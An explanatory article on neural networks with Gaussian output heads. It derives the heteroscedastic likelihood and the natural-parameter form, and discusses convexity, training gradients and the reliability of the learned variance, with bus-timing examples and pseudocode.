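# Neural networks that predict a Gaussian mean and variance: the exponential-family derivation and the reliability of the learned variance

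## What does a network with a Gaussian output predict?

Regression means predicting a number from an input, such as a bus's journey time from its route. An ordinary regression network outputs one number per input and does not estimate how far off it may be. A network with a Gaussian head has an output layer that produces two numbers per input, which together determine a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over the target, the quantity to be predicted. The curve is centred on the mean μ, and its width depends on the variance σ². The standard deviation σ, the square root of the variance, is the predicted size of a typical error. If the predicted distribution is correct, about 68% of targets fall within one σ of the mean and about 95% within two.

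The method is more than thirty years old and still widely used. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) calls such models mean-variance networks and treats them as a common starting point for uncertainty estimates in deep learning. Many of the more elaborate methods, including those that average several networks, contain a Gaussian head.

### From squared error to the Gaussian likelihood

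Ordinary regression trains a network on pairs of an input x and a target y, adjusting the weights to minimize the average of (y − μ(x))², where μ(x) is the network's output. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) shows that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best output at x is the average of all the targets that occur at x. If trips on a bus route take 30 minutes on average, the best output is 30, whether single trips scatter around that figure by one minute or by ten.

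The same training procedure follows from an assumption about probability. Suppose the targets at x have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The density of an observed target y is

p(y | x) = (1/√(2πσ²)) · exp(−(y − μ)²/(2σ²)),

and minus the logarithm of this density is

−log p(y | x) = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log 2π.

This quantity is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. It is low when the model gave a high density to the observed target. If σ² is one fixed number for all inputs, the first and last terms do not depend on the network's output, and the factor 1/(2σ²) only rescales the middle term, so the same weights minimise the NLL and the squared error. Squared-error training is therefore Gaussian maximum likelihood with a constant variance. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (Stirn, Wessels and colleagues, 2022) calls such a model "implicitly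 homoscedastic", where homoscedastic means having one noise variance for all inputs. Bishop adds that the best single value of σ² is the mean squared error after training.

One number for all inputs is often a poor description. A bus on an empty ring road keeps better time than a bus through the city centre. The heteroscedastic version lets the variance depend on the input, and the first term of the NLL then has to stay in the loss. Without the constant, the loss for one example is

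L = ½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))²/(2σ²(x)).

A larger variance raises the first term of the loss and lowers the second, and a smaller variance does the reverse. For an error of 4 minutes, the loss is about 1.89 at σ = 4, 2.80 at σ = 16 and 8.00 at σ = 1. The loss for a single error is lowest when σ equals the size of that error, and it rises much more when σ is too small than when it is too large by the same factor. The network learns the variance from the errors of its predicted mean, so the training data don't need to include the correct variances.

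### The architecture and its origin

The design goes back to 1994, when Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, added an "auxiliary output unit" for the variance to an ordinary regression network. A variance must be positive, but a network's raw output can have any sign, so they passed it through an exponential. Such a function is called a link function. The other common choice is the softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which is also positive but grows only linearly for large z.

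In *Learning Local Error Bars*, Nix and Weigend gave the variance unit its own hidden layer, which received connections from both the input and the mean's hidden layer. They had tried connecting the variance unit directly to the mean's hidden layer but got worse results, because features that suit the mean may not suit the noise. *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2023) observes that modern versions typically just add a second output node to the shared layers. (It describes the original design as two sub-networks that share only the input layer, which omits the connection from the mean's hidden layer.) Sharing layers takes little computation, and with images or text it lets the variance output reuse basic features instead of relearning them.

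In the most common arrangement today, an input passes through shared layers to two outputs. One gives μ directly, and the other gives σ² through a link function. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) has the network output log σ², which avoids a possible division by zero in the loss. These are all forms of the mean-variance parameterisation. The alternative is to output the Gaussian's two natural parameters and compute the mean and variance from them.

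Nix and Weigend did not simply minimise the new loss from the first step. They split the data into halves and trained in three phases:

1. Fit the mean on the first half with a constant variance, and stop when the error on the second half is lowest.
2. Freeze the mean and fit the variance unit to the squared errors on the second half.
3. Split the data afresh and train all the weights together on the full loss.

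The second phase swaps the halves because the mean may have fitted some of the noise in the first half. Its errors there would then be too small, and a variance fitted to them would be too small as well.

They tested the scheme on artificial data, for which the true mean and variance are known. The targets were sin(3x)·sin(5x) plus noise whose variance changed with x, with 1,000 points for training and 100,000 fresh points for evaluation. The average NLL on the fresh points was 0.882 with a constant variance and 0.462 after the third phase. The true mean and variance functions scored 0.441, so there was little room for improvement. Of the fresh targets, 67.0% fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% of an exact Gaussian. This is a very easy test, with one input dimension and noise that really is Gaussian, but it shows that a network with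 two outputs, trained on the NLL, can recover a varying noise level from inputs and targets alone.

### What the variance output estimates

With unlimited data one can calculate exactly which variance the loss favours. Let the targets be y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true function and the noise ε has mean zero and variance v(x). Hold the network's mean μ(x) fixed, right or wrong, and look at the squared error on new targets at one input x. Since y − μ(x) = ε + (f(x) − μ(x)), and the noise averages to zero, the cross term disappears from the expected square:

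S(x) = E[(y − μ(x))² | x] = v(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))².

The expected loss at x is ½ log σ² + S(x)/(2σ²). Its derivative with respect to σ² is 1/(2σ²) − S(x)/(2σ⁴), which is negative when σ² is below S(x), zero at S(x) and positive above it. The best variance is therefore

σ²(x) = S(x) = v(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²,

the noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, derive the result for a single shared variance and extend it to variances that depend on the input. Nothing in the calculation requires the noise to be Gaussian. Only its mean and variance enter.

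Suppose trips on the bus route average 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and the network predicts a mean of 33. The noise variance is 16 and the squared error of the mean is 9, so the best variance output is their sum, 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 minutes. From that output alone, we can't tell a noisy route from a badly modelled one.

If the network can also adjust the mean, the loss is lowest at μ = f, where the misfit term is zero and the variance output equals the noise variance. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) confirms that the true mean minimises the loss, but shows training runs in which the predicted mean stays far from it. Some misfit nearly always remains in real networks, because they are trained on finite data and with some form of regularisation (any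 technique that stops them from following the training targets too closely).

Nix and Weigend had already seen this in their second experiment, on a recorded series of laser intensities. The instrument rounded each value to a whole number, so the measurement error could not exceed 0.5. But the predicted standard deviations ranged from 0.5, a minimum they had imposed, to 6.92. The larger values therefore had to come almost entirely from misfit, and Nix and Weigend took the variance output to show where their model was poor. It was useful for this but somewhat too low. On points outside the training set, 88.0% of targets fell within two predicted standard deviations, compared with 95.4% for a correct Gaussian.

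Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give a cleaner demonstration because they chose the noise themselves. Their target function oscillates rapidly at small x, where there is almost no noise, and flattens out at large x, where there is a lot. They trained ten networks with Gaussian heads from different random starting weights and averaged the results. In the oscillating region, the networks failed to fit the function and predicted far too much noise. Over the whole test set, the estimated noise level was off by 0.235 on average with 100 training points and by 0.122 with 500. Most of that improvement came at large x. The overestimate persisted in the oscillating region because the predicted noise still included the error from oscillations the networks had failed to fit.

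Whether the misfit term is a defect depends on what the variance is used for. It inflates an estimate of an instrument's noise, and Zhang and colleagues treat it as a bias to remove. But an interval meant to contain the next observed target needs both the noise and misfit terms, because both contribute to the difference between the target and the prediction. *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* calls this a prediction interval, and uses "confidence interval" for one that concerns only the distance between the estimate and the true function.

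### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the target and would remain even if the true function were known. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function itself, due to limited data. For example, suppose trip times on two bus routes have a standard deviation of 4 minutes around each route's average, with 400 trips recorded on the first route and 4 on the second. The aleatoric uncertainty is 4 minutes on both routes. The epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty about the average, which is 4/√400 = 0.2 minutes on the first route and 4/√4 = 2 minutes on the second. Recording more trips would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty, but adding an input such as the time of day might reduce the aleatoric uncertainty by making some of the variation predictable.

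A Gaussian head is usually said to express only aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal's reason is that ordinary training produces a single set of weights. Epistemic uncertainty would appear as differences between the predictions of the many functions that fit the data about equally well, and a single set of weights gives only one of those functions. For the two bus routes, the head might output a standard deviation near 4 minutes in both cases, which would not show that one estimate is based on a hundredth as much data as the other.

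Their experiment on depth estimation from photographs fits this account. They trained on a quarter, a half and all of a dataset called Make3D, and obtained a separate epistemic estimate from the spread of repeated predictions with random parts of the network switched off. The epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78. The variance from the output head stayed near 0.5 throughout, and it did not rise on unrelated indoor photographs either. (The loss here used a Laplace distribution, a more sharply peaked relative of the Gaussian, but the design was otherwise the same.)

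The variance output can also include some epistemic uncertainty. By the formula above, it includes the misfit of the mean, and any misfit that more data would remove is epistemic by definition. Jordahn and colleagues say that the variance absorbs the total residual error, and that users then treat all of it as aleatoric. The variance output includes only the epistemic uncertainty that produces visible errors on the data used to fit it, and even this part can be missing. On Make3D, test error fell by a third between the smallest and the largest training set while the learned variance hardly changed, probably because a flexible network can keep its errors on the training images small however few there are.

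### Training, held-out and shifted data

It therefore matters which data the errors come from. Training data are the examples used to fit the network's mean. Held-out data are labelled examples from the same source that are not used to fit the mean. They are used to fit, rescale or check the variance, like the second half of the data in Nix and Weigend's second phase. Shifted data come from a different distribution, such as bus trips in a snowstorm for a network trained only on summer trips.

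The formula for the best variance assumes new targets that the mean has not been fitted to. Held-out data meet this condition, but training data do not, so training errors tend to be too small. The training loss included no errors on shifted inputs, so the variance the network predicts for them is an extrapolation. Jiménez and colleagues therefore count distribution shift as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty.

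A trustworthy variance matches the squared error of the predicted mean on average, which is the simplest form of calibration. It should also match for each kind of input, because a variance that is too small on city routes and too large on the ring road can still be right on average. Finally, it should grow when the input is unlike anything in the training data, which serves as a warning.

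## How do the mean and variance follow from the exponential-family form?

The natural parameters of a Gaussian come from writing its density in the exponential-family form, which many other distributions share. Their main advantage is that the loss is convex in them (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training could get stuck), whereas it is not convex in the mean and variance.

### The Gaussian as an exponential family

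An exponential family is a set of distributions whose densities all have the form

p(y; η) = h(y) · exp(η · T(y) − A(η)).

T(y) is a fixed list of functions of the target, the sufficient statistics. The natural parameters η are a list of numbers of the same length, and η · T(y) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The factor h(y) does not depend on η. The log-partition function A(η) makes the density integrate to one, so it has to be

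A(η) = log ∫ h(y) · exp(η · T(y)) dy.

T and h define the family, and η picks out one distribution within it. The Poisson, Bernoulli and gamma distributions also have this form.

To put the Gaussian into it, take the logarithm of the density and expand the square, (y − μ)² = y² − 2μy + μ²:

log p(y) = (μ/σ²) · y − (1/(2σ²)) · y² − μ²/(2σ²) − ½ log σ² − ½ log 2π.

Only the first two terms contain y. In each of them, a function of y multiplies a number that depends only on μ and σ². Matching them to η · T(y) gives

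T(y) = (y, y²), η1 = μ/σ², η2 = −1/(2σ²).

The constant −½ log 2π goes into h(y), and the remaining terms make up the log-partition function, A = μ²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ². To write A in terms of η, solve the two definitions for the variance and the mean, which gives σ² = −1/(2η2) and μ = η1σ² = −η1/(2η2). Then μ²/(2σ²) becomes −η1²/(4η2), and ½ log σ² becomes −½ log(−2η2), so

A(η) = −η1²/(4η2) − ½ log(−2η2).

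*Deep Probabilistic Graphical Modeling* (2021) lists the Gaussian in this form. Other texts put the minus sign elsewhere. For example, *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) pairs η2 = +1/(2σ²) with the statistic −y². Mixing formulas from sources with different sign conventions can produce a negative variance.

The first natural parameter, η1, can be any real number, but the second, η2, must be negative (*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, 2017). Otherwise exp(η1y + η2y²) does not approach zero in both directions, so its integral over y is infinite. The precision, 1/σ², equals −2η2, and η1 is the mean multiplied by the precision.

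### Recovering the mean and variance

Solving the two definitions has already given the conversion formulas. They also follow from differentiating A, and this second route leads on to the convexity result. For any exponential family,

∂A/∂ηᵢ = ∫ Tᵢ(y) h(y) exp(η · T(y)) dy / ∫ h(y) exp(η · T(y)) dy = E[Tᵢ(y)].

The denominator is exp(A), so the ratio is the average of Tᵢ(y) under the density itself. *SING* (2025) calls these averages the mean parameters of the family. For the Gaussian there are two of them:

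E[y] = ∂A/∂η1 = −η1/(2η2)

E[y²] = ∂A/∂η2 = η1²/(4η2²) − 1/(2η2).

The variance is E[y²] − E[y]². The first term of E[y²] is exactly the square of E[y], so subtracting it leaves

σ² = −1/(2η2).

Suppose a network predicts how many minutes late a bus will arrive, and for one trip it predicts μ = 3 and σ² = 4. The natural parameters are η1 = 3/4 = 0.75 and η2 = −1/8 = −0.125. Converting these back gives σ² = 1/0.25 = 4 and μ = 0.75/0.25 = 3. The formula for the second moment gives 0.5625/0.0625 + 1/0.25 = 9 + 4 = 13, which equals μ² + σ².

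The loss also agrees. Without the constant, the negative log-likelihood in natural form is

L = A(η) − η1y − η2y².

Here A is 1.125 + 0.693 = 1.818. If the bus arrives 5 minutes late, L = 1.818 − 3.75 + 3.125 = 1.193. The mean-variance formula also gives ½ log 4 + 2²/8 = 1.193. The two parameterisations assign the same loss to the same prediction and differ only in the numbers the network outputs.

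Changing η2 alone changes both the mean and the variance. If η2 moves from −0.125 to −0.25 while η1 stays at 0.75, the variance halves from 4 to 2 square minutes, but the mean also halves, from 3 to 1.5 minutes. To halve the variance and keep the mean at 3 minutes, the network has to double both η1 and η2.

### Convexity in the natural parameters

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A smooth function of two variables is convex if its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, shows no downward curvature in any direction.

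In L = A(η) − η1y − η2y², the terms that contain the target are linear in η and add no curvature. The Hessian of the loss is therefore the Hessian of A, whatever the target turns out to be. Differentiating E[Tᵢ] once more gives

∂²A/∂ηᵢ∂ηⱼ = E[TᵢTⱼ] − E[Tᵢ]E[Tⱼ],

which is the covariance of Tᵢ and Tⱼ. For the Gaussian, the entries are

- ∂²A/∂η1² = −1/(2η2) = σ², the variance of y
- ∂²A/∂η1∂η2 = η1/(2η2²) = 2μσ², the covariance of y and y²
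- ∂²A/∂η2² = −η1²/(2η2³) + 1/(2η2²) = 4μ²σ² + 2σ⁴, the variance of y².

The Hessian of A is the covariance matrix of y and y², so the curvature of A in the direction (a, b) is the variance of ay + by², which cannot be negative. The variance is zero only if ay + by² is constant, which for a Gaussian y requires a = b = 0. The curvature is therefore positive in every direction, and the allowed region η2 < 0 is a half-plane, which is convex, so the loss is strictly convex in η1 and η2 jointly. The determinant of the Hessian is 2σ⁶, or −1/(4η2³). For the bus, the entries are 4, 24 and 176, and the determinant is 4 · 176 − 24² = 128.

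All of this applies to exponential families in general, not just the Gaussian. *k-MLE* (2012) cites a proof of strict convexity for these families that uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Sums of convex functions are convex, so the result holds for any number of targets. Suppose two trips with identical inputs arrive 1 and 5 minutes late. The total loss has zero slope where the predicted E[y] and E[y²] equal the observed averages, which are 3 and (1 + 25)/2 = 13. The Gaussian in the example above has these moments, so by convexity its parameters, μ = 3 and σ² = 4, are the only best fit.

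Convexity does not guarantee that a best fit exists. With a single target of 5, the observed averages of y and y² are 5 and 25, so the variance is zero, which no allowed η2 can give. If the predicted mean is 5, the loss falls without limit as the predicted variance approaches zero. This case is common because training data usually contain only one target for each exact input.

### The same loss in the mean and variance

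Write v for σ². The second derivatives of L = ½ log v + (y − μ)²/(2v) are

- ∂²L/∂μ² = 1/v
- ∂²L/∂μ∂v = (y − μ)/v²
- ∂²L/∂v² = (y − μ)²/v³ − 1/(2v²).

The terms with (y − μ)² cancel in the determinant, leaving −1/(2v³) = −1/(2σ⁶). Immer, Palumbo and colleagues (2023) use this determinant in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* to show that the Hessian is never positive definite. Because the determinant is negative everywhere, the surface curves up in one direction and down in another at every point, like a saddle.

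In the simplest case, the predicted mean is exactly right and the loss is ½ log v, which is not convex in the variance v. The loss is 0 at v = 1 and 1.10 at v = 9, an average of 0.55, but at the midpoint, v = 5, it is 0.80. Averaging the natural parameters of the same two predictions instead gives a Gaussian with the same mean and a precision of 5/9, midway between their precisions of 1 and 1/9. Its loss is 0.29, which is below the average.

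*On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2023) examines the second derivative of the loss with respect to the variance v. It is positive only where v < 2(y − μ)², so even with the mean fixed, the loss stops being convex once the predicted variance exceeds twice the squared error.

The loss for one target is indefinite everywhere, but the average loss over several targets that share an input is not. If those targets have variance s² among themselves, the determinant is s²/v⁴ − 1/(2v³), which is positive when v < 2s². For the two late buses, s² = 4, so the average loss is locally convex wherever the predicted variance is below 8, a region that includes the best fit. Indefinite curvature is therefore a problem for a search that starts with far too large a variance, but not for one that starts near the best fit.

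Most networks output log σ² instead of σ², which changes the determinant to −(y − μ)²/(2σ⁴). This is still negative whenever the predicted mean differs from the target. Le, Smola and Canu (2005) noted in *Heteroscedastic Gaussian Process Regression* that the loss in this form is convex in each output separately but not in both jointly.

### What survives in a network

The convexity result concerns η1 and η2, but training adjusts weights. If J is the matrix of derivatives of (η1, η2) with respect to the weights w, the chain rule gives the Hessian in the weights as

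∇²L = Jᵀ(∇²A)J + Σᵢ (∂L/∂ηᵢ) ∇²ηᵢ.

The first term never contributes negative curvature, because ∇²A is positive definite. The second can contribute curvature of either sign, and it disappears only when the natural parameters are linear in the weights.

Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues set η1(x) = ψ(x) · w1 and η2(x) = −φ(x) · w2, where ψ and φ are fixed lists of features of the input and the entries of φ and w2 are positive. This makes the loss jointly convex in all the weights. They also prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones as the data grow, if the features are right and the data are varied enough to determine the weights.

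A deep network learns its features, so the second term remains. For example, a network with one linear hidden unit computes η1 = a·b·x from two weights a and b. The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give identical predictions, but at their midpoint, (0, 0), the network outputs η1 = 0 for every input. If the two settings fit the data well, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so the loss is not convex in the weights of a deep network. Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues state that the guarantees do not carry over to their network version.

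Convexity can fail even before the hidden layers come in, because of the link function that keeps η2 negative. Let f1 and f2 be the network's two raw outputs. A common choice is

η1 = f1, η2 = −½ exp(f2).

The loss in the raw outputs is L = ½ exp(f2)·y² − f1y + ½ f1²·exp(−f2) − ½ f2. Its second derivatives are σ² for f1 twice, −μ for the mixed term and (y² + μ²)/(2σ²) for f2 twice. The determinant is

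½(y² + μ²) − μ² = ½(y² − μ²).

The determinant is negative whenever |μ| exceeds |y|, meaning the predicted mean is further from zero than the target. With μ = 3, the determinant is 8 for a bus that arrives 5 minutes late and −4 for one that arrives 1 minute late.

The table compares four choices of output. The last column shows where the average loss for the two late buses (targets of 1 and 5) curves upwards in every direction.

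| The two outputs | Determinant for one target | Upward curvature for targets 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| μ and σ² | −1/(2σ⁶) | where σ² < 8 |
| μ and log σ² | −(y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) | where 1 < μ < 5 |
| η1 and η2 | 2σ⁶ | everywhere |
| f1 and f2, with η2 = −½ exp(f2) | ½(y² − μ²) | where −3.6 < μ < 3.6 |

With the exponential link, the loss is therefore guaranteed to curve upward only in a region around the solution, much as with the direct forms. That region also depends on where zero lies on the target scale. If the two targets were 101 and 105, the best mean would be 103, and the loss would stop curving upward at about 103.02. This is a good reason to standardise the targets (shift and rescale them to mean zero and variance one) before using natural parameters.

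### Link functions, forward pass and loss

With the exponential link, σ² = exp(−f2), so the second raw output is −log σ². A network that outputs μ and log σ² has the opposite sign on its second output. Apart from that sign, the two designs differ only in the first output, which is μ/σ² in the exponential-family design.

The link includes the factor ½ so that when both raw outputs are zero, the prediction has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as standardised targets. Regularisation that pulls the weights towards zero therefore pulls the prediction towards a sensible default.

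The alternative is the softplus, η2 = −log(1 + exp(f2)), which gives a variance of 1/(2 log 2) = 0.72 at f2 = 0. The two links differ most at small variances. To reach σ² = 0.01, the exponential link needs f2 = 4.6, while the softplus needs f2 = 50 because it is nearly linear in f2 there. This near-linearity also means that the softplus adds little curvature, so the loss stays convex in the raw outputs unless the mean is very far off. At large variances, the softplus is close to an exponential, and the loss stops being convex in the same way as with the exponential link.

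In pseudocode, with `prec` for the precision 1/σ² = −2·η2:

```
function forward(x, link):
    f1, f2 = network(x)                  # two unrestricted numbers
    if link == "exponential":
        f2   = clip(f2, -14, 14)         # σ² between about 1e-6 and 1e6
        prec = exp(f2)
    if link == "softplus":
        prec = 2 * (softplus(f2) + 1e-6) # never exactly zero
    eta1 = f1
    eta2 = -prec / 2
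    mean     = -eta1 / (2 * eta2)
    variance = -1 / (2 * eta2)
    return mean, variance, prec

function loss(y, mean, prec):
    return 0.5 * prec * (y - mean)^2 - 0.5 * log(prec)
```

The last line is the natural-form loss with its square completed, −η2(y + η1/(2η2))² − ½ log(−2η2). Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) use this form in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*. The expanded form, A(η) − η1y − η2y², which is used in the code published by Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, is mathematically equal, but calculating it can require subtracting huge numbers that nearly cancel. For a mean of 1,000, a standard deviation of 0.1 and a target of 1,000.1, the squared-error part of the loss should be 0.5. In the expanded form, it is the difference between terms of about 50 and 100 million. Neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are 4 to 8 apart, so the 0.5 is lost to rounding.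 Standardising the targets makes this less likely, and subtracting the mean from the target first avoids most of the error.

The other safeguards keep the precision away from zero. Unlike the mean-variance form, which is at risk when the variance is close to zero, this form breaks down at very large variances, because converting to a mean divides by the precision. The small constant in the softplus branch prevents that. Library versions of the softplus are also safer than a literal log(1 + exp(f2)), which in single precision rounds to zero once f2 falls below about −17.

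A clipped output receives no gradient while it is outside the permitted range, so training cannot bring it back. PyTorch's built-in *GaussianNLLLoss* takes a mean and a variance and replaces any variance below 10⁻⁶ with that value. It leaves this replacement out of the gradient calculation, so a variance that has become too small still receives a gradient. A network with natural outputs f1 and f2 can also use this loss if it first converts them to a mean and variance. Automatic differentiation then carries the gradients back through the conversion.

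### From Gaussian processes to deep networks

The natural parameterisation came into heteroscedastic regression through Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown function as random and predict its value at a new input from the values at similar inputs. Standard Gaussian process regression assumed the same noise variance at every input. Yuan and Wahba, and independently Cawley and colleagues, had already let the noise vary in closely related methods. They modelled the mean and the log variance, which gave a non-convex problem with possible local optima.

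In 2005, Le and colleagues replaced those two functions with μ/σ² and 1/σ². (Their second parameter has no factor of −½ because their statistic, −½y², includes it.) Both functions were linear in the coefficients to be fitted, so the problem was convex and they could solve it with Newton's method, which uses the Hessian to choose each step. The usual procedure of fitting the mean and variance in turns could take over 100 rounds in their implementations, while the joint problem needed only a few iterations. Smola's slides, *Exponential Families in Feature Space*, present a matrix version of the same convex problem, with the factor −½ included.

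Le and colleagues did not need a link function to keep the precision positive. The term −½ log(1/σ²) in the loss goes to infinity as the precision approaches zero, so a search that always lowers the loss cannot cross into zero or negative precision. They still capped each step at 95% of the distance to the boundary. Ordinary network training has no such check, and a single step could make η2 positive, which is why the later network versions need an exponential or a softplus. Le and colleagues also found that shrinking their coefficients to zero made the precision zero and the variance infinite, so they added a positive constant to the precision.

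They also argued that a model of μ uses as much of its flexibility on noisy regions as on quiet ones, although the noisy observations are less reliable, and that modelling η1 = μ/σ² corrects this. Whether it does depends on the data. If buses on every route are 3 minutes late on average, and the variance ranges from 1 on one route to 9 on another, the mean is constant, but η1 has to vary from 3 down to 0.33, so it is as complicated as the noise.

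Immer, Schultheiss and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks through work on causal inference. They wanted to tell from paired observations whether X causes Y or Y causes X. They assumed a location-scale model, Y = f(X) + g(X)·N, in which the cause sets both the average of the effect and the size of the noise N. Their method fits the model in both directions and picks the direction with the higher likelihood. A fit stuck in a poor local optimum could reverse the conclusion, so they developed a model with fixed features, which has a convex loss. For cases where the right features are unknown, they added a small network with the link η2 = −½ exp(f2). The network lacks guarantees, but it found the correct direction for every pair in five synthetic collections.

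Later the same year, Immer, Palumbo and colleagues applied the parameterisation to larger networks, including convolutional networks for images, and tried both the exponential and the softplus link. The loss is not convex in the weights, but its convexity in η1 and η2 helped them estimate epistemic uncertainty with a Laplace approximation. This approximation describes the plausible weights around a trained solution by a Gaussian whose width depends on the curvature of the loss, and the width is meaningless wherever the curvature is negative. They approximate the curvature by keeping only the first term of the chain rule above, Jᵀ(∇²A)J, which is never negative in natural parameters. The corresponding term can be negative if the Hessian is taken in μ and σ². For networks that output a mean and variance, they therefore convert to natural parameters, take the curvature there and convert back,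 which gives a diagonal matrix with entries 1/σ² and 1/(2σ⁴).

They also argued that the natural form gives simpler gradients and more stable training. Bahl and colleagues adopted it for that reason in particle physics, where networks approximate scattering amplitudes that are slow to calculate. These amplitudes determine the probability of each outcome of a particle collision.

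## How does the choice of parameters change training?

Two networks that predict the same Gaussian have the same loss, but training can still move them in different directions. Each step changes the weights according to the derivatives of the loss, and these depend on which two parameters of the Gaussian the network outputs.

### Gradients in the mean and variance

Differentiating L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²) gives

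∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

∂L/∂σ² = 1/(2σ²) − (y − μ)²/(2σ⁴) = (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

Training moves each output against its gradient, so the mean moves towards the target and the variance towards the squared error. How far they move depends heavily on the current variance. For an error of 4 minutes, the gradient for the mean has size 4 at σ = 1 but only 0.016 at σ = 16. The gradient for the variance is −7.5 at σ = 1 and 0.0018 at σ = 16, so training corrects a variance that is too small quickly and one that is too large only slowly. A network that outputs log σ² corrects a variance that is too large faster, because the gradient for this output is σ² times as large (−7.5 at σ = 1 and 0.47 at σ = 16). The gradient for the mean stays the same.

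Dividing by the variance makes sense if the variance is real noise. One late bus on an erratic route is weak evidence of that route's average, so it should have little influence on the fit. But the variance output also includes the misfit of the mean, which may account for most of it early in training. The loss then reduces the influence of points that the network could fit but has not fitted yet.

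### The feedback loop

Seitzer and colleagues describe how this can become self-reinforcing:

1. Early in training, the network fits some regions of the input better than others.
2. The predicted variance grows to match the errors in the badly fitted regions and shrinks in the well-fitted ones.
3. The factor 1/σ² reduces the share of the mean's gradient that comes from the badly fitted points.
4. The network therefore improves mostly where it is already accurate. The variance falls further there, and the badly fitted points lose still more of their share.

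Once σ² matches the squared error, the gradient for the mean is (μ − y)/(μ − y)² = 1/(μ − y), so an error of 10 produces a gradient of size 0.1, and an error of 0.1 produces one of size 10. In squared-error training, the gradient is the error itself, so it grows with the error. For the mean, NLL training is equivalent to squared-error training that samples each point with probability proportional to 1/σ².

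The synthetic example is a sine wave, y = 0.4 sin(2πx), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. The data are 1,000 evenly spaced points covering twelve full waves, from x = 0 to x = 12. The network had two hidden layers of 128 units. With squared error, it reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates. With the NLL, it still had not fitted the whole wave after 10 million. Across the different random seeds and optimiser settings tried, no NLL run brought the root mean squared error (RMSE) below 0.1, although 0.01 was achievable.

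The network first learned roughly the best straight line through the wave, with a variance that matched the remaining errors. Training is slow to leave this state because the errors above and below the line nearly cancel, which leaves only a small overall gradient for the mean. The fit then began to improve slowly from the left. A flat line through this wave has a typical error of 0.28, so the calibrated variance is 0.08 where the fit is still flat, compared with 0.0001 where it is good. The well-fitted points therefore get 800 times the weight of the others. Seitzer and colleagues tracked the equivalent sampling probability during training and found that it fell to about 0.00001 in the badly fitted region, a hundredth of the 0.001 each point would have under uniform sampling.

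The same thing happened in ObjectSlide, a less artificial simulated task in which the network predicts how an object will move given its current state and an agent's action. The network trained with the NLL predicted high variances for a fraction of the examples and largely failed to learn from them. These were the examples with non-trivial physical interactions, which mattered most for the task. The test RMSE was 0.0192, compared with 0.0068 when training with squared error.

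The loop doesn't always appear. On another synthetic curve, with 500 points and noise that grew with x, the network fitted the mean with every loss tested. The sine wave is especially hard because the network learns it slowly and the data have almost no noise, so the gap between fitted and unfitted regions becomes very large.

### Gradients in the natural parameters

The loss in natural form is L = A(η) − η1y − η2y², and the derivatives of A are E[y] = μ and E[y²] = σ² + μ². The gradients are therefore

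∂L/∂η1 = μ − y

∂L/∂η2 = σ² + μ² − y².

Neither gradient is divided by the variance. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues write the second as σ² − (y² − μ²) and describe the pair as "separate residuals for mean and variance". If the residuals were separate, it would be an advantage, because an error in the mean would not affect the variance.

The description is only partly right. The variance should match (y − μ)², not y² − μ², and the two differ by 2μ(y − μ). Writing the second gradient with the correct residual gives

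∂L/∂η2 = [σ² − (y − μ)²] + 2μ(μ − y).

The last term is the mean's residual multiplied by 2μ. It disappears only if the predicted mean is zero or already equals the target.

The effect is easy to calculate for the bus with μ = 3, σ² = 4 and y = 5. The squared error is 4, which equals the variance, so the variance should stay where it is. The gradients are −2 and 4 + 9 − 25 = −12. A step of size ε against them adds 2ε to η1 and 12ε to η2. From the conversion formulas, a small change in the natural parameters changes the mean and variance by

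Δμ = σ²·Δη1 + 2μσ²·Δη2 = 4·2ε + 24·12ε = 296ε

Δσ² = 2σ⁴·Δη2 = 32·12ε = 384ε.

The variance was already right, yet it moves even further than the mean. Shifting the target scale by 3 minutes, so that μ = 0 and y = 2, leaves the error and the variance unchanged but changes the gradients to −2 and 0. The mean then moves by 8ε and the variance does not move.

These are first-order results, and an actual step can be much worse. With ε = 0.01, the uncentred bus moves to η1 = 0.77 and η2 = −0.005, which gives a mean of 77 minutes and a variance of 100. A slightly larger step would make η2 positive. The centred bus's mean moves from 0 to 0.08.

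The exponential link makes this effect much smaller. With η2 = −½ exp(f2), the same step on the raw outputs moves the uncentred mean by 12.5ε and the variance by 6ε. The centred bus again moves by 8ε and 0. But if the bus's target were 105 and its predicted mean 103, the mean would move by about 5,300ε and the variance by about 206ε, so the targets still need to be centred.

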